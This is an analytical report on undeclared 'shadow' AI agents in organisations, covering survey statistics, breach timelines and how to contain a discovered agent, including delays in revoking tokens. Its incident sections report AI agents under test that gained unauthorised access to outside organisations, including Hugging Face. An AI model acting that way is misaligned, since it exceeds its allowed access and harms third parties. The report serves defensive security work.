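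If the 418 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error on the 82% figure would be about four percentage points, but they were probably volunteers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Age of Autonomous Action*, which appears to be the invitation to this survey, offered a prize draw for gift cards and headphones. It also listed shadow agents as a topic, which gave people who had dealt with such agents more reason to take part. It advertised about 29 questions in five minutes, or roughly ten seconds per question, so few respondents can have checked an inventory before answering.

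An earlier Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by Zenity, another seller of agent security products, received 445 responses in September and November 2025. In the resulting report, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 54% reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. That range is too broad to distinguish a firm with one forgotten script from a firm with 90 agents in its payment systems.

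A third Alliance survey, commissioned by the identity software company Strata, had 285 responses, and 58% of the organisations put their total number of agents in the same range of 1 to 100. The Alliance says the answers show confusion about what counts as an autonomous agent. Only 21% of organisations kept a real-time register of their agents, and another 32% had records that they did not update in real time. If an organisation has no register, all its agents are undeclared, including those the security team knows well. Respondents at such organisations probably took "unsanctioned" or "unknown" to mean an agent they personally had not heard of.

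*Unmanaged AI poses new 'shadow agent' crisis* (Gibson, 2026) reports on a survey of organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa by Veeam, which sells data backup and security software. Of those surveyed, 67% said employees were creating autonomous AI workflows that IT could not fully track, rising to 79% in Germany. This statement is easy to agree with, since an IT department that knows about every workflow but lacks logs for one could truthfully agree.

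Survey results on incidents also differ. In the Token survey, 65% of respondents reported at least one security incident involving an agent in the past year, against 47% in the Zenity survey a few months earlier. Incidents may have become more common, but the surveys also had different volunteers and different questionnaires, which the sponsors helped to write. In the Zenity survey, 53% said agents had exceeded their permissions and 8% said this never happened. Zenity's chief executive stretched this result in the company's release by describing such violations as routine for "9 in 10 organizations", a number he can reach only by counting everyone who did not answer "never".

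These surveys contain little about detection and response times. The Zenity release gives a range of hours or even days, without a breakdown. For the Token survey, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports that 59% of organisations monitor their agents mainly at intervals, and Simko reports that 16% monitor them continuously. Only 11% automatically block an agent that exceeds its scope. In most of these organisations, an agent could therefore run for some time before the next check, and a person would still have to stop it.

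### Why 68% and 82% can both be true

In the Token survey, 68% of respondents had high confidence in their visibility into their agents, although 82% had found one they did not know about. The Cloud Security Alliance treats the second figure as contradicting the first. If the same people answered both questions, at least 50% of them (68 + 82 − 100) were confident and had found an unknown agent, which is at least 73% of the confident group.

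A person can consistently give both answers. Someone who knows about 195 of an organisation's 200 agents has a good view of them and may still come across one of the other five. The Alliance gives this explanation too, distinguishing operational visibility from assurance. Operational visibility is a reasonable sense of what is running, which is enough for everyday management. Assurance is confidence that every agent is known and under control. The 82% figure is evidence against assurance, but the 68% may have been claiming only operational visibility.

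The questions also cover different times. A team that found three agents in March, bought a discovery tool in June and answered the survey in January could report both the discoveries and its new confidence, and the discoveries may have led to that confidence.

The wording of a confidence question also affects the answers. In the Zenity survey, only 16% were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to AI agents, and 44% had little or no confidence. Both surveys reached IT and security professionals within a few months of each other. Knowing which agents exist is easier than noticing when one misbehaves, so the gap between 16% and 68% may reflect the different questions more than any change in the organisations.

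Finding an unknown agent also requires somebody to look. If an organisation has k unknown agents, and each has an independent chance r of turning up during the year, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

An organisation with fewer unknown agents can be more likely to answer "yes" to the survey because it searches more thoroughly. If it had ten unknown agents and a 30% chance of finding each, its probability of answering "yes" would be 97%. An organisation that had 50 unknown agents but hardly searched, with a 1% chance of finding each, would have a 39% probability of answering "yes".

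The 18% who reported no discovery may therefore include organisations with no shadow agents and organisations that never searched. A breakdown by monitoring habits would help tell them apart. If organisations with continuous monitoring reported more discoveries than the rest, the 82% figure would partly reflect how thoroughly organisations search.

### Breach studies and counts of employees

IBM's annual study of data breaches covers shadow AI more broadly. The Ponemon Institute carries out the study, and IBM, which sells security software, sponsors it. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reports that the share of security incidents involving shadow AI more than doubled in a year to 43%. *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson,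 gives the earlier figure as 20%. These are the only two years of data, because IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) was the first edition to study shadow AI.

Another law firm, Alston & Bird, describes these incidents as unauthorised use of AI tools by employees. This description would include pasting customer records into a chatbot, so the number of incidents involving an agent could be much smaller. Because every organisation in the study had a breach, the 43% figure does not measure how many organisations have shadow AI or how likely shadow AI is to cause a breach. The rise could reflect wider use of AI, or investigators who now ask about it.

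The two law firms also disagree about which group the 68% figure for organisations without AI governance policies describes. Baker Donelson applies it to organisations that had an AI-related incident, and Alston & Bird to all breached organisations. AI-related breaches made up 21% of the total, so the figure is based on roughly 126 organisations in the first case and 602 in the second.

The study's average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach covers breaches of every kind, including ransomware and stolen passwords. It is not a figure for shadow agents either, since an agent may run for years without causing a breach.

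Verizon's 2026 breach report found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on company devices, with or without permission, and that 67% of users reached AI services through accounts that did not belong to the company, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026). Personal accounts matter for discovery because the company's identity provider has no record of them. These figures count people, most of whom may have used only chatbots rather than agents.

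The number of employees counted as AI users depends on the period measured. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) uses data from LayerX, a browser security company. About 18% of employees wrote a prompt to an AI tool in a week, 30% in a month and 41% in a quarter. A count of agents also depends on the period.

Security staff can report only what they have noticed, so surveys of employees are a useful check. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. People who conceal a chatbot may also conceal an agent, although the study did not measure that. If they do, surveys of security staff will undercount agents.

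### How far the figures can be compared

The counts and surveys agree most closely on where to search. In the Token survey, respondents most often found unknown agents in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on language model platforms (47%), followed by developer-created workflows and software services with built-in automation (40% each). Snyk's scan found agent tools on many developers' machines. But Snyk scanned only developers' machines, so its results cannot show whether accountants or marketers have fewer agents. Security teams may also find more agents in scripting environments because they search there more often.

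The quantities are much harder to reconcile. For a company with 1,000 employees, Reco's rate implies 414 unsanctioned tools and Obsidian's average implies 79 agents, while the Zenity survey suggests only that such a company might well have between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. All three could be right about the same company, because Reco includes browser extensions, Obsidian includes approved agents, and the survey records a person's estimate. There is no conversion factor between counts of tools, servers, agents and employees who use them.

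None of these figures is a rate for organisations in general. The field counts come from customers of security companies, who may have bought the product because they had unusually many agents, which would make the counts too high, or because they were unusually careful, which would make them too low. The totals don't show which effect is stronger. The surveys have a similar problem because their respondents volunteered. A larger sample from the same group would not remove the bias in either case. For example, Snyk's 1.39 million repositories all belong to its customers, and scanning ten million of its customers' repositories would produce the same bias.

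Estimating how common undeclared agents are across organisations would require a random sample of organisations, one definition of an agent, and a comparison of the agents found with each organisation's register. It would also require an estimate of how many agents the search missed, based on the overlap between sources or on how many deliberately planted agents the search found.

A single organisation can measure its own trend more easily, if it can tell an increase in agents from an improvement in its search. Suppose a team finds 40 shadow agents in January using proxy logs, adds endpoint sensors in the spring, and finds 65 in June. Before reporting a rise of more than 60%, it should count how many of the 65 appear in the proxy logs. If 42 do, the count from the original method has barely changed, and the other 23 may have been running since before January.

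## Reported incidents and their timelines

Reports of individual incidents sometimes show how long an undeclared agent runs before somebody notices it, which the counts and surveys cannot show because they contain few dates. In 2026, attackers got into the hosting company Vercel through an AI tool that an employee had connected to a work account. Later that year, several organisations reported that agents they were testing had taken unauthorised action against outsiders.

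### The breach at Vercel

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. On 19 April 2026, it disclosed that an attacker had entered some of its internal systems and read settings belonging to a limited number of customers. These settings, called environment variables, often hold passwords and access keys for other services. Vercel (2026) traced the attack to Context.ai, a small company whose AI tool a Vercel employee used.

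That tool, the Context AI Office Suite, let people work with AI agents to produce documents, presentations and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), Vercel was not a customer, but at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted the tool "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai adds that Vercel's settings for Google Workspace, the mail and document service behind that account, appear to have allowed such broad permissions. Context.ai has an interest in pointing to Vercel's settings, and Vercel's own bulletin does not mention the permissions.

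Neither company says whether Vercel had approved the tool. It was a consumer product that an employee signed up for individually, so it was probably not on any register. That would make its agents shadow agents.

An attacker broke into Context.ai's cloud servers and probably stole several users' OAuth tokens. The attacker used a Vercel employee's token to take over that employee's Google account and then their Vercel account, and from there reached the systems that held customers' settings.

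The attacker was a person or a group, and neither company reports that Context.ai's agents did anything wrong. Because the attackers moved quickly and knew Vercel well, Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, strongly suspected that AI had sped up their work. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) describes that inference as a matter of interpretation. Even if he is right, the AI was the attackers' own tool. The employee's agent mattered only because its maker held a key to the employee's account.

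### Confirmed, reported and unknown dates

In the table below, "confirmed" means that the company concerned published the date, and "reported" means that the date comes from anyone else. Several reported dates come from two companies that sell security products, Trend Micro and Securonix (*Vercel April 2026 Security Breach*, 2026).

| Event | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Context.ai launches the Office Suite | June 2025 | Confirmed (*Security Update*) |
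| Vercel employee grants the tool access | Between June 2025 and March 2026 | Exact date unknown |
| Malware infects a Context.ai employee's computer | About February 2026 | Reported (Trend Micro, Securonix) |
| Context.ai detects and stops the intruder on its servers | March 2026 | Confirmed, but the day is unknown (*Security Update*) |
| Attacker enters the Vercel employee's Google account | March 2026 | Event confirmed, date reported (Trend Micro) |
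| Google removes Context.ai's browser extension from its store | 27 March 2026 | Reported (Securonix) |
| OpenAI warns a Vercel customer about a leaked key | 10 April 2026 | Reported by that customer only (Trend Micro) |
| Vercel detects the intrusion | By 19 April 2026 | Exact date unknown |
| Vercel cuts off the attacker | Unknown | Unknown |
| Vercel and Context.ai disclose the incident | 19 April 2026 | Confirmed by both |
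| Vercel closes the incident | 16 October 2026 | Confirmed (Vercel) |

Trend Micro labels the February infection "confirmed" and cites Context.ai's bulletin among its sources. However, Context.ai's statement of 19 April does not mention malware or February, so the table lists the date as reported rather than confirmed.

Vercel's time to contain is impossible to calculate because Vercel has not published when it noticed the attacker or when it cut off the attacker's access. Vercel finished all its repairs on 16 October, 180 days after disclosure, but that date can't be used as the end of containment because the attacker may have lost access months earlier.

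The time taken to detect the tool itself is almost as uncertain. If the employee connected it on the day it launched and Vercel first noticed it on 19 April, it went unnoticed for about ten and a half months. If the employee connected it in March, it went unnoticed for a few weeks at most.

A company can record an incident as contained too early, as Context.ai's timeline shows. In March, it stopped the intruder, hired the security company CrowdStrike to investigate, informed one affected customer and shut down the servers. It learned only on 19 April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' tokens before the shutdown. A report written in early April would have recorded the incident as detected and contained within a month.

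The warning of 10 April is also hard to interpret. The customer said the leaked key had never existed outside Vercel. If so, it had leaked at least nine days before Vercel told its customers to replace their keys. This does not show that Vercel knew about the breach by then. The date Vercel found out matters because some legal reporting deadlines start when an organisation becomes aware of a breach.

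### Twenty-two months or two

On 20 April, Trend Micro reported that the intrusion had begun around June 2024 and lasted about 22 months. It labelled the June 2024 date "confirmed" and attributed it to a statement by Rauch, although Context.ai did not launch the Office Suite until a year after that date. A day later, Trend Micro revised its analysis, moved the start to February 2026, shortened the duration to about two months and apologised for having overstated how many customers' secrets the attacker could read.

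An error of this size can distort response statistics. If nine breaches lasted two months each and a tenth, Vercel, is recorded at 22 months, the mean duration is four months, but it falls to two with the corrected figure. The median is two months in both cases, so it is the safer summary for a small collection of incidents. The analyst should also record which version of a report each number came from, because a figure copied on 20 April may still be in use long after the correction.

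The corrected figure runs from the infection of a computer at Context.ai to Vercel's public disclosure. It covers events at two companies and includes any time between detection and disclosure, so it still does not measure Vercel's response. Recording it as "time to detect" would mix it with figures that measure something else.

After disclosure, Vercel widened its log search and found a few more compromised accounts. It also found some that attackers appeared to have compromised separately, outside Vercel's systems.

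### The record that could have revealed the tool

The OAuth grant was the record most likely to reveal the tool before the attack, because Context.ai's application would have been on Vercel's list of connected applications from the day the employee approved it. The compromise potentially affected hundreds of users across many organisations, so after the breach Vercel published the application's identifier so that administrators elsewhere could search for it.

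A scan of the employee's laptop would have found no agent, because the suite ran on Context.ai's servers. A proxy log would have shown at most visits to Context.ai's website.

A team that relies on logs of new grants could still miss an old one. Trend Micro notes that many Google Workspace subscriptions keep OAuth audit logs for six months by default. If the employee connected the tool in June 2025, the log entry would have expired by January 2026, but the grant would still have been active. Reconciliation should therefore start from the list of current grants.

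The grant would have looked like a productivity tool with very broad access, so somebody who found it would still have had to judge that access excessive and revoke it before the attacker used the token. Detection becomes harder after a theft, because an intruder with a stolen token uses permissions that an employee granted.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The agent at Vercel only provided a way in, but in July 2026 agents themselves broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had not registered these agents, but its employees had not introduced them either, so they were intruders rather than typical shadow agents. The case is useful mainly because the companies published detailed dates.

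Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had entered part of the company's infrastructure. The company's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, had detected the intrusion earlier that week. Hugging Face did not yet know which model the system ran on. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents ran on its models, which it had been testing, and credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems.

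Hugging Face later published a fuller reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). In a passage quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company says the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure. The roughly 17,600 actions it recovered span about four and a half days, from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, and include some activity from before the agents got in.

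If the agents' last recovered action marks the end of the intrusion, detection and containment together took about two and a half days. Hugging Face has not published the time of the first alert, so it is unclear how much of that time detection took. The agents spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches staff within minutes on any day. That change suggests the weekend delayed the response, although Hugging Face does not report a delay.

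According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents first gained unintended internet access on 26 May, and an internal team observed such access before the end of the month. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand the broader significance of the agents' activity. The investigation that uncovered the full activity began with a security alert on 19 July, and OpenAI started stopping the test runs that day. OpenAI's time to detect was therefore a few days if measured to the internal team's first observation, or 54 days if measured to the alert.

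OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face on 20 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that it had already revoked them because of the attack. By then, Hugging Face had stopped the agents and publicly announced the intrusion without knowing where the agents came from.

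OpenAI reported on 28 July that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and said it would notify the owners. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies one affected organisation as a customer of the cloud company Modal, whose own infrastructure was not compromised.

### Two more cases from AI testing

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own past tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, in incidents dating back to April. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It contacted the organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed anything.

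For the earliest incidents, detection therefore took between 12 and 16 weeks. Stopping the tests within a day prevented new incidents, but one day was not the containment time for the old ones, because those runs may have ended long before. The affected organisations could not replace exposed passwords or keys until they knew about the access, so their containment time began no earlier than 27 July.

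Detection was faster at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that took unauthorised action against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agents' activity within minutes and had ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

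An outsider, the maintainer of a public software project, had also become suspicious and refused code that one of the agents had submitted. AISI acknowledges that its alert came from general security monitoring and that monitoring designed for the test could have caught the behaviour sooner.

| Organisation | Who noticed | Time to detect | Time to stop the activity after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
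| Vercel | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Hugging Face | Its own monitoring | Up to about 2.5 days | Not published separately |
| OpenAI | An internal team, later a security alert | A few days, or 54 days | Began stopping tests on the day of the alert |
| Anthropic | Its own review of past tests | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest incidents | Stopped all such tests on the day the review began |
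| AISI | Its own security monitoring | About three days | Within one hour |

Where both times are available, detecting the problem took much longer than stopping the tests. But OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were stopping their own tests, so they knew which runs to stop and had the authority to do so. A company that discovers an unfamiliar script on a server may first have to find out who owns it and what depends on it. AISI's one hour is therefore a poor benchmark for containing a shadow agent in an ordinary business.

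### From single cases to frequencies

The Vercel breach shows that an attacker can move from an AI tool's maker into a company's internal systems through access that one employee granted to the tool. A security team can use the case to check whether its own employees could grant the same access and whether anyone would notice.

The case does not show how often such grants lead to a breach, because that would require counting similar grants at other companies, including those no attacker used. Even for Context.ai, the public record contains only one known misuse of a token and a rough estimate of hundreds of potentially affected users, which is too little to calculate a rate.

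The AI developers' cases do include the total number of test runs, but the rates differ widely. Anthropic found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unauthorised actions in ten of 122 runs, or about one in 12, a rate nearly 2,000 times as high. The two organisations counted different things, and AISI's runs were all difficult security challenges with internet access deliberately provided and some safeguards switched off. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. Alspach (2026), in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams*, also notes that these cases may not apply broadly to businesses that do not test such models.

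Disclosure dates are also a poor guide to trends. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI all disclosed incidents between 21 July and 5 August, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). In Meta's case, which US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) raised in a letter to the company, a model broke into an unnamed organisation during a security test. A chart of disclosures would show a surge that summer, but Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April and were discovered only because OpenAI's announcement prompted a search.

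Published cases leave out incidents that nobody noticed and many that organisations kept private. Serious breaches are more likely to become public, which can make the typical incident look worse than it is. Detection times can look too short because they exclude agents that were never found. If a company has ten shadow agents, finds four within a week and never finds the other six, its average recorded detection time will be less than a week.

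## Investigating and containing a discovered agent

After an alert, a security team has to learn enough to stop the right program without destroying evidence or disrupting anyone's work. The team usually confirms that the program is an agent, finds its owner, lists its credentials and the systems it can reach, saves the logs, chooses a response, and then registers or retires the agent. If the agent is deleting files or sending data out of the company, the team contains it first.

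### What official guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) counts a violation of an organisation's own security or acceptable use policy as an incident in its current guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). If the policy requires staff to register agents, a shadow agent is an incident even if it has done no damage. Without such a rule, the team would have to show that the agent endangers information or systems, so it makes sense to write the rule before starting the search.

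Nelson and colleagues advise teams to rank incidents by risk rather than handle them in the order they arrive, using factors such as how critical the affected systems are, what data is involved and whether the organisation can recover. The policy should also name who may disconnect or shut down a system. Otherwise an analyst who finds an agent on a Saturday may be able to stop it but lack the authority. The guidance, which replaces a 2012 edition, leaves detailed procedures to each organisation because technology changes too fast for a fixed document.

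The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six agencies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. It recommends that organisations develop and test procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent. It also recommends credentials that expire when a job is complete, automatic limits on an agent that behaves unexpectedly, and a way to return to a known good state. It gives no containment deadline in hours.

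Most of these measures must be in place before the agent starts, so they help little with an agent nobody registered. The main exception is the rule that systems should refuse any agent or key missing from the register, though it doesn't catch a script that uses an employee's own login.

### Confirming the agent and finding its owner

Suppose python.exe on the accounts clerk's laptop triggers an alert by connecting to a model provider and starting a command shell. The process's command line usually includes the script's location, so the analyst can open the file and check whether it passes the model's answers to the shell in a loop. The analyst should also search the register for the script's location and the clerk's account, because the matching step may have failed to recognise an approved agent.

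The clerk, who can explain why she built the agent, is the first person to ask about it, but other owners may matter too. Nelson and colleagues point out that the owners of affected systems and business processes can say what to protect or restore first. Here, that includes the head of accounts, who knows what happens if no reminders go out this week.

*Turning Discovery into Action* (Sanjana Y, 2026), a guide from the identity software company JumpCloud, lists what to ask about a discovered agent: what it does, who deployed it, what it can access, which permissions it holds and whether it is still running. The last question matters because an agent may still have working credentials after its project has ended. The guide recommends retiring the agent by default if nobody can identify an owner within 48 hours.

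### Listing its access and saving the evidence

An agent's access is often wider than its task. The clerk's agent needs one folder and one mailbox, but it has all her rights. The analyst therefore needs to list both the credentials the agent uses and everything those credentials open. NHIMG, which publishes guidance on accounts and keys that belong to software, recommends checking API keys (strings that identify a program to a service), OAuth grants, service accounts, file stores, ticketing systems and webhooks (addresses that start an automation when another program contacts them).

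The agent's settings files and environment variables contain some of these credentials, and the identity provider and cloud logs record others. The analyst should note which other people and programs use the same credentials, because revoking a shared key cuts them off too.

The team should save evidence next, because several responses destroy it. Stopping a process, for example, closes its connections and erases the contents of its memory. Before doing so, the team should save the command line, the process tree, the connections, and copies of the script and settings files, and store them where the agent cannot alter or delete them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise recommend isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs.

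Nelson and colleagues ask teams to preserve the integrity and origin of incident data and to restrict who can read it. Teams can do much of this by recording who copied each file, when, and from which machine. The script's working folder may hold customers' names and the clerk's private messages, so the limits on collecting employees' data still apply during an investigation.

### Five responses and what they interrupt

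The responses below run from mildest to strongest.

| Response | What it interrupts | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the user | Nothing, unless the user stops the agent | All the agent's activity |
| Narrow permissions | Tasks that need the removed rights, including those of anyone who shares the account | The rest of the agent's work |
| Revoke credentials | Work through the revoked accounts, including other programs that share them | Work on local files, and remote access until existing tokens stop working |
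| Block traffic | The agent's contact with its model, and other software that uses the blocked address | Scripts and scheduled jobs the agent has already created |
| Stop the process | The current run, possibly halfway through a task | Scheduled restarts, and any other program that holds the same tokens |

Narrowing permissions is hard when the agent and the employee share an account, because the employee loses the same rights. Removing a single OAuth grant is easier because it affects only the application that received it. An agent that is denied access may try another way to finish its task, so the team should monitor it after the change.

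Blocking traffic to a model provider can also disrupt approved software that uses the same provider. Blocking by address also cuts off any unrelated sites that share the provider's addresses. Blocking does not stop an agent that switches to a relay or uses a local model.

### Why stopping the process does not end access

A token works for any program that holds it. If the analyst stops the clerk's script, the mail service will still accept the same token from another process or computer. A scheduled job may restart the script the next morning, or an MCP server that the agent launched may still be running with its own key. When the agent runs on a supplier's servers, like the tool in the Vercel breach, the analyst has no local process to stop and can only contain the agent by removing its access.

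Revoking credentials has the opposite weakness. The agent loses access to its remote accounts, but it can still change files on the laptop, and if it runs on a local model it can keep working indefinitely. Fully containing a local agent therefore usually requires both steps, plus removing whatever would restart it.

Revocation also takes time, because most identity systems use two kinds of token. A program presents an access token with each request. When that token expires, usually after a short time, the program uses a longer-lived refresh token to get a new access token. Revoking the refresh token prevents this renewal, but the current access token may keep working until it expires.

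### How long revoked credentials keep working

Access tokens from Microsoft's identity provider, Entra, last one hour by default. Microsoft tells administrators to cut off a user by disabling the account, revoking its refresh tokens and disabling the user's devices. No program can then obtain new tokens for that account, but applications that rely on access tokens accept the current one until it expires. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) puts this delay at up to 90 minutes. Some applications also run their own login sessions, which Entra cannot end.

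Some Microsoft services, including Exchange, SharePoint and Teams, support a faster method that lets them reject a token before it expires. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* describes how Entra notifies these services when an administrator disables an account or revokes its tokens. This may take up to 15 minutes. The program holding the token also has to support the method, and a home-made script may not. Because access can be revoked faster, tokens in these sessions last up to 28 hours.

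Milder measures can be slower than stronger ones. If an administrator removes an account from a group to narrow its permissions, the change may take up to a day to reach services such as Exchange and SharePoint. When the change is urgent, Microsoft recommends also revoking the user's sessions, which makes the user sign in again.

Google's access tokens for users also last an hour, but administrators can revoke them directly. According to *All access tokens aren't created equal* (2023), a revoked token typically stops working within a few seconds. Waiting for the grant to lapse won't stop an agent that runs every day, because a Google refresh token expires only after six months of disuse, according to WorkOS, which sells login software.

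Changing the password, a common first reaction, leaves some access open. Under Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, applications built on Apps Script, Google's tool for automating its office software, keep their access even if they read mail. IMAP mail sessions also stay open until their access token expires, usually within an hour.

In a test described in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Joe Leon of the security company Aikido created and deleted a Google key ten times, sending three to five requests a second after each deletion. The keys kept working for about 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of around 16. The delay matters for agents because some of these keys give access to Gemini, Google's model. Gemini keys in a newer format stopped working after about a minute, and service account keys after about five seconds. Google closed Leon's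 report as "won't fix".

Leon advises allowing 30 minutes after deletion. That margin is sensible but not a guarantee. Even if an eleventh deletion behaved like the first ten, it would have a 1 in 11 chance of taking longer than all of them. Testing a deleted key is also unreliable. One minute after deletion, Google accepted 79% of requests in one trial and 5% in another. At a 5% acceptance rate, ten independent test requests would all fail about 60% of the time, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the key had stopped working.

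On Amazon Web Services (AWS), people and programs often work through a role, which is a temporary set of permissions. A role session lasts one hour by default and up to 12 hours if an administrator allows it, according to the AWS security blog. Other temporary credentials can last up to 36 hours. A team can cut off access before the credentials expire, because AWS checks permissions at every request. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that a policy denying all actions also applies to credentials already issued, though it may take a few minutes to take effect.

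Denying all access to a role disrupts everyone who uses it, but an administrator can limit the denial to one session or person. Amazon also offers a command that cancels a role's existing sessions. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, this command does not block anyone who takes on the role again afterwards, so an agent that can still log in could start a new session.

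The order of the steps matters. For users who sign in through Amazon's central login service, AWS's *Revoke active IAM role sessions created by permission sets* puts the denial first. The administrator then removes the user's assignments, deletes the active login session and disables the user. An administrator who disables the user before deleting the session can't end that session from the console until the user is enabled again. The denial should stay in place for at least 12 hours, because lifting it earlier could restore permissions to a role session that is still valid.

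| Credential | How long it lasts if nobody intervenes | How long it can work after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Entra access token | 1 hour by default | Until it expires, up to 90 minutes according to Insinuator |
| Entra access token with continuous access evaluation | Up to 28 hours | Up to 15 minutes |
| Google user access token | 1 hour | Typically a few seconds |
| Google API key, older format | Until somebody deletes it, unless it has an expiry date | About 8 to 23 minutes in Leon's tests |
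| AWS role session | 1 hour by default, up to 12 | A few minutes after a denial policy |

These delays set a minimum for any containment deadline that relies on revocation. If a team revokes all of an agent's credentials at the same moment, the slowest one determines when access ends:

earliest certain containment = time of revocation + longest delay

In the example from the first section, a scan detected an agent at 9:00 and a colleague revoked its access at 15:00, so the time to contain was six hours, assuming the revocation took effect immediately. If the agent had just received an Entra token that lasted 90 minutes, it could have kept acting until 16:30, making the time to contain seven and a half hours. Stopping the agent's process at 15:00 would have prevented those extra 90 minutes of access only if no other program held the token.

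### Containment in seconds inside a monitored agent

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that builds containment into the agent itself. It checks for harm each time the agent finishes using a tool. A developer writes rules in plain language, each with a tool that triggers the check, a condition to look for and a remedy. For example, one rule checks whether the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder and, if so, tells it to delete the copy. The agent's own model checks whether the condition is met and carries out the remedy. The system then ends the task and writes a new rule to block similar plans in future, which the researchers call eradication.

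The researchers tested the system on three agents that used OpenAI's GPT-5: one that wrote and ran code, one that handled objects in a simulated home, and one that operated a web browser. They gave the agents 1,210 risky tasks and counted only those in which the agent caused an incident. The system detected 542 of 567 incidents with the code agent (96%), all 143 with the household agent and 44 of 47 with the browser agent (94%). It raised no false alarms in 85 harmless tasks with the household and browser agents, but those tasks took 40% to 44% longer with the checks on.

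| Agent | Check (seconds) | Response (seconds) | Eradication (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 6.9 | 10.5 | 49.3 |
| Household | 8.6 | 22.2 | 94.0 |
| Browser | 11.7 | 25.9 | 36.3 |

The check time runs from when a rule is triggered until the system recognises the incident, and the response time covers the remedy. Together they took about 17 to 38 seconds.

A team that has just found a shadow agent can't expect anything similar. AIR works only if a developer has connected it to the agent's loop, and nobody did that for an agent the organisation didn't know about. Its timing also starts with the system already monitoring a known agent, with rules for the relevant risk, so it leaves out the slow parts of a shadow agent investigation, such as finding the owner and getting permission to act. The remedy also depends on the agent complying, whereas an outside team has to work through accounts,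 networks and processes. Xiao and colleagues warn against comparing their times with the usual figures for security breaches, which often run to days or months.

A fast response also can't undo every action. The researchers did not score the remedy for 445 of the code agent's 567 incidents because they considered the harm irreversible, as when the agent posted a sensitive file online. An organisation could still use a system like AIR on an agent after registering it, mainly to limit further harm.

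### Whether to notify, watch or block

Canale and Soulis favour telling the user, so their detector sends her a notice, records that she has acknowledged it, and leaves the agent running. The case for this is strong when the user built the agent for ordinary work, because she can explain it quickly and may switch it off herself. Notices also let people know they are being monitored.

Canale and Soulis also doubt that bans work. They cite a mathematical model of employees bringing their own AI tools to work, in which a ban left the remaining risk close to what it would have been without one. That result depends on the model's assumptions and does not come from observing employees. A notice, however, does not stop the agent. It also warns anyone with something to hide, and even an innocent user may delete the script out of embarrassment, so the team should save the evidence before the notice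 appears.

Watching silently gives the team time to learn what the agent does. A few weeks of logs might reveal a monthly task or another program that depends on the agent's output. Nelson and colleagues accept that responders sometimes have to weigh a quick recovery against a fuller investigation, but they warn that deliberately leaving an attacker active is dangerous because the attacker could reach more systems. They advise discussing the plan with lawyers first. A shadow agent is usually not an attacker, but it too can do more damage while the team watches.

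NHIMG recommends that the team isolate the agent's credentials, tools and data before deciding what to do with it, because an agent can act and spread its access faster than people can review it. Sanjana Y instead recommends assessing the agent before changing anything, since an immediate shutdown could break an important process. Neither guide includes data on how well its approach works. JumpCloud sells software for managing agents once a customer has found them.

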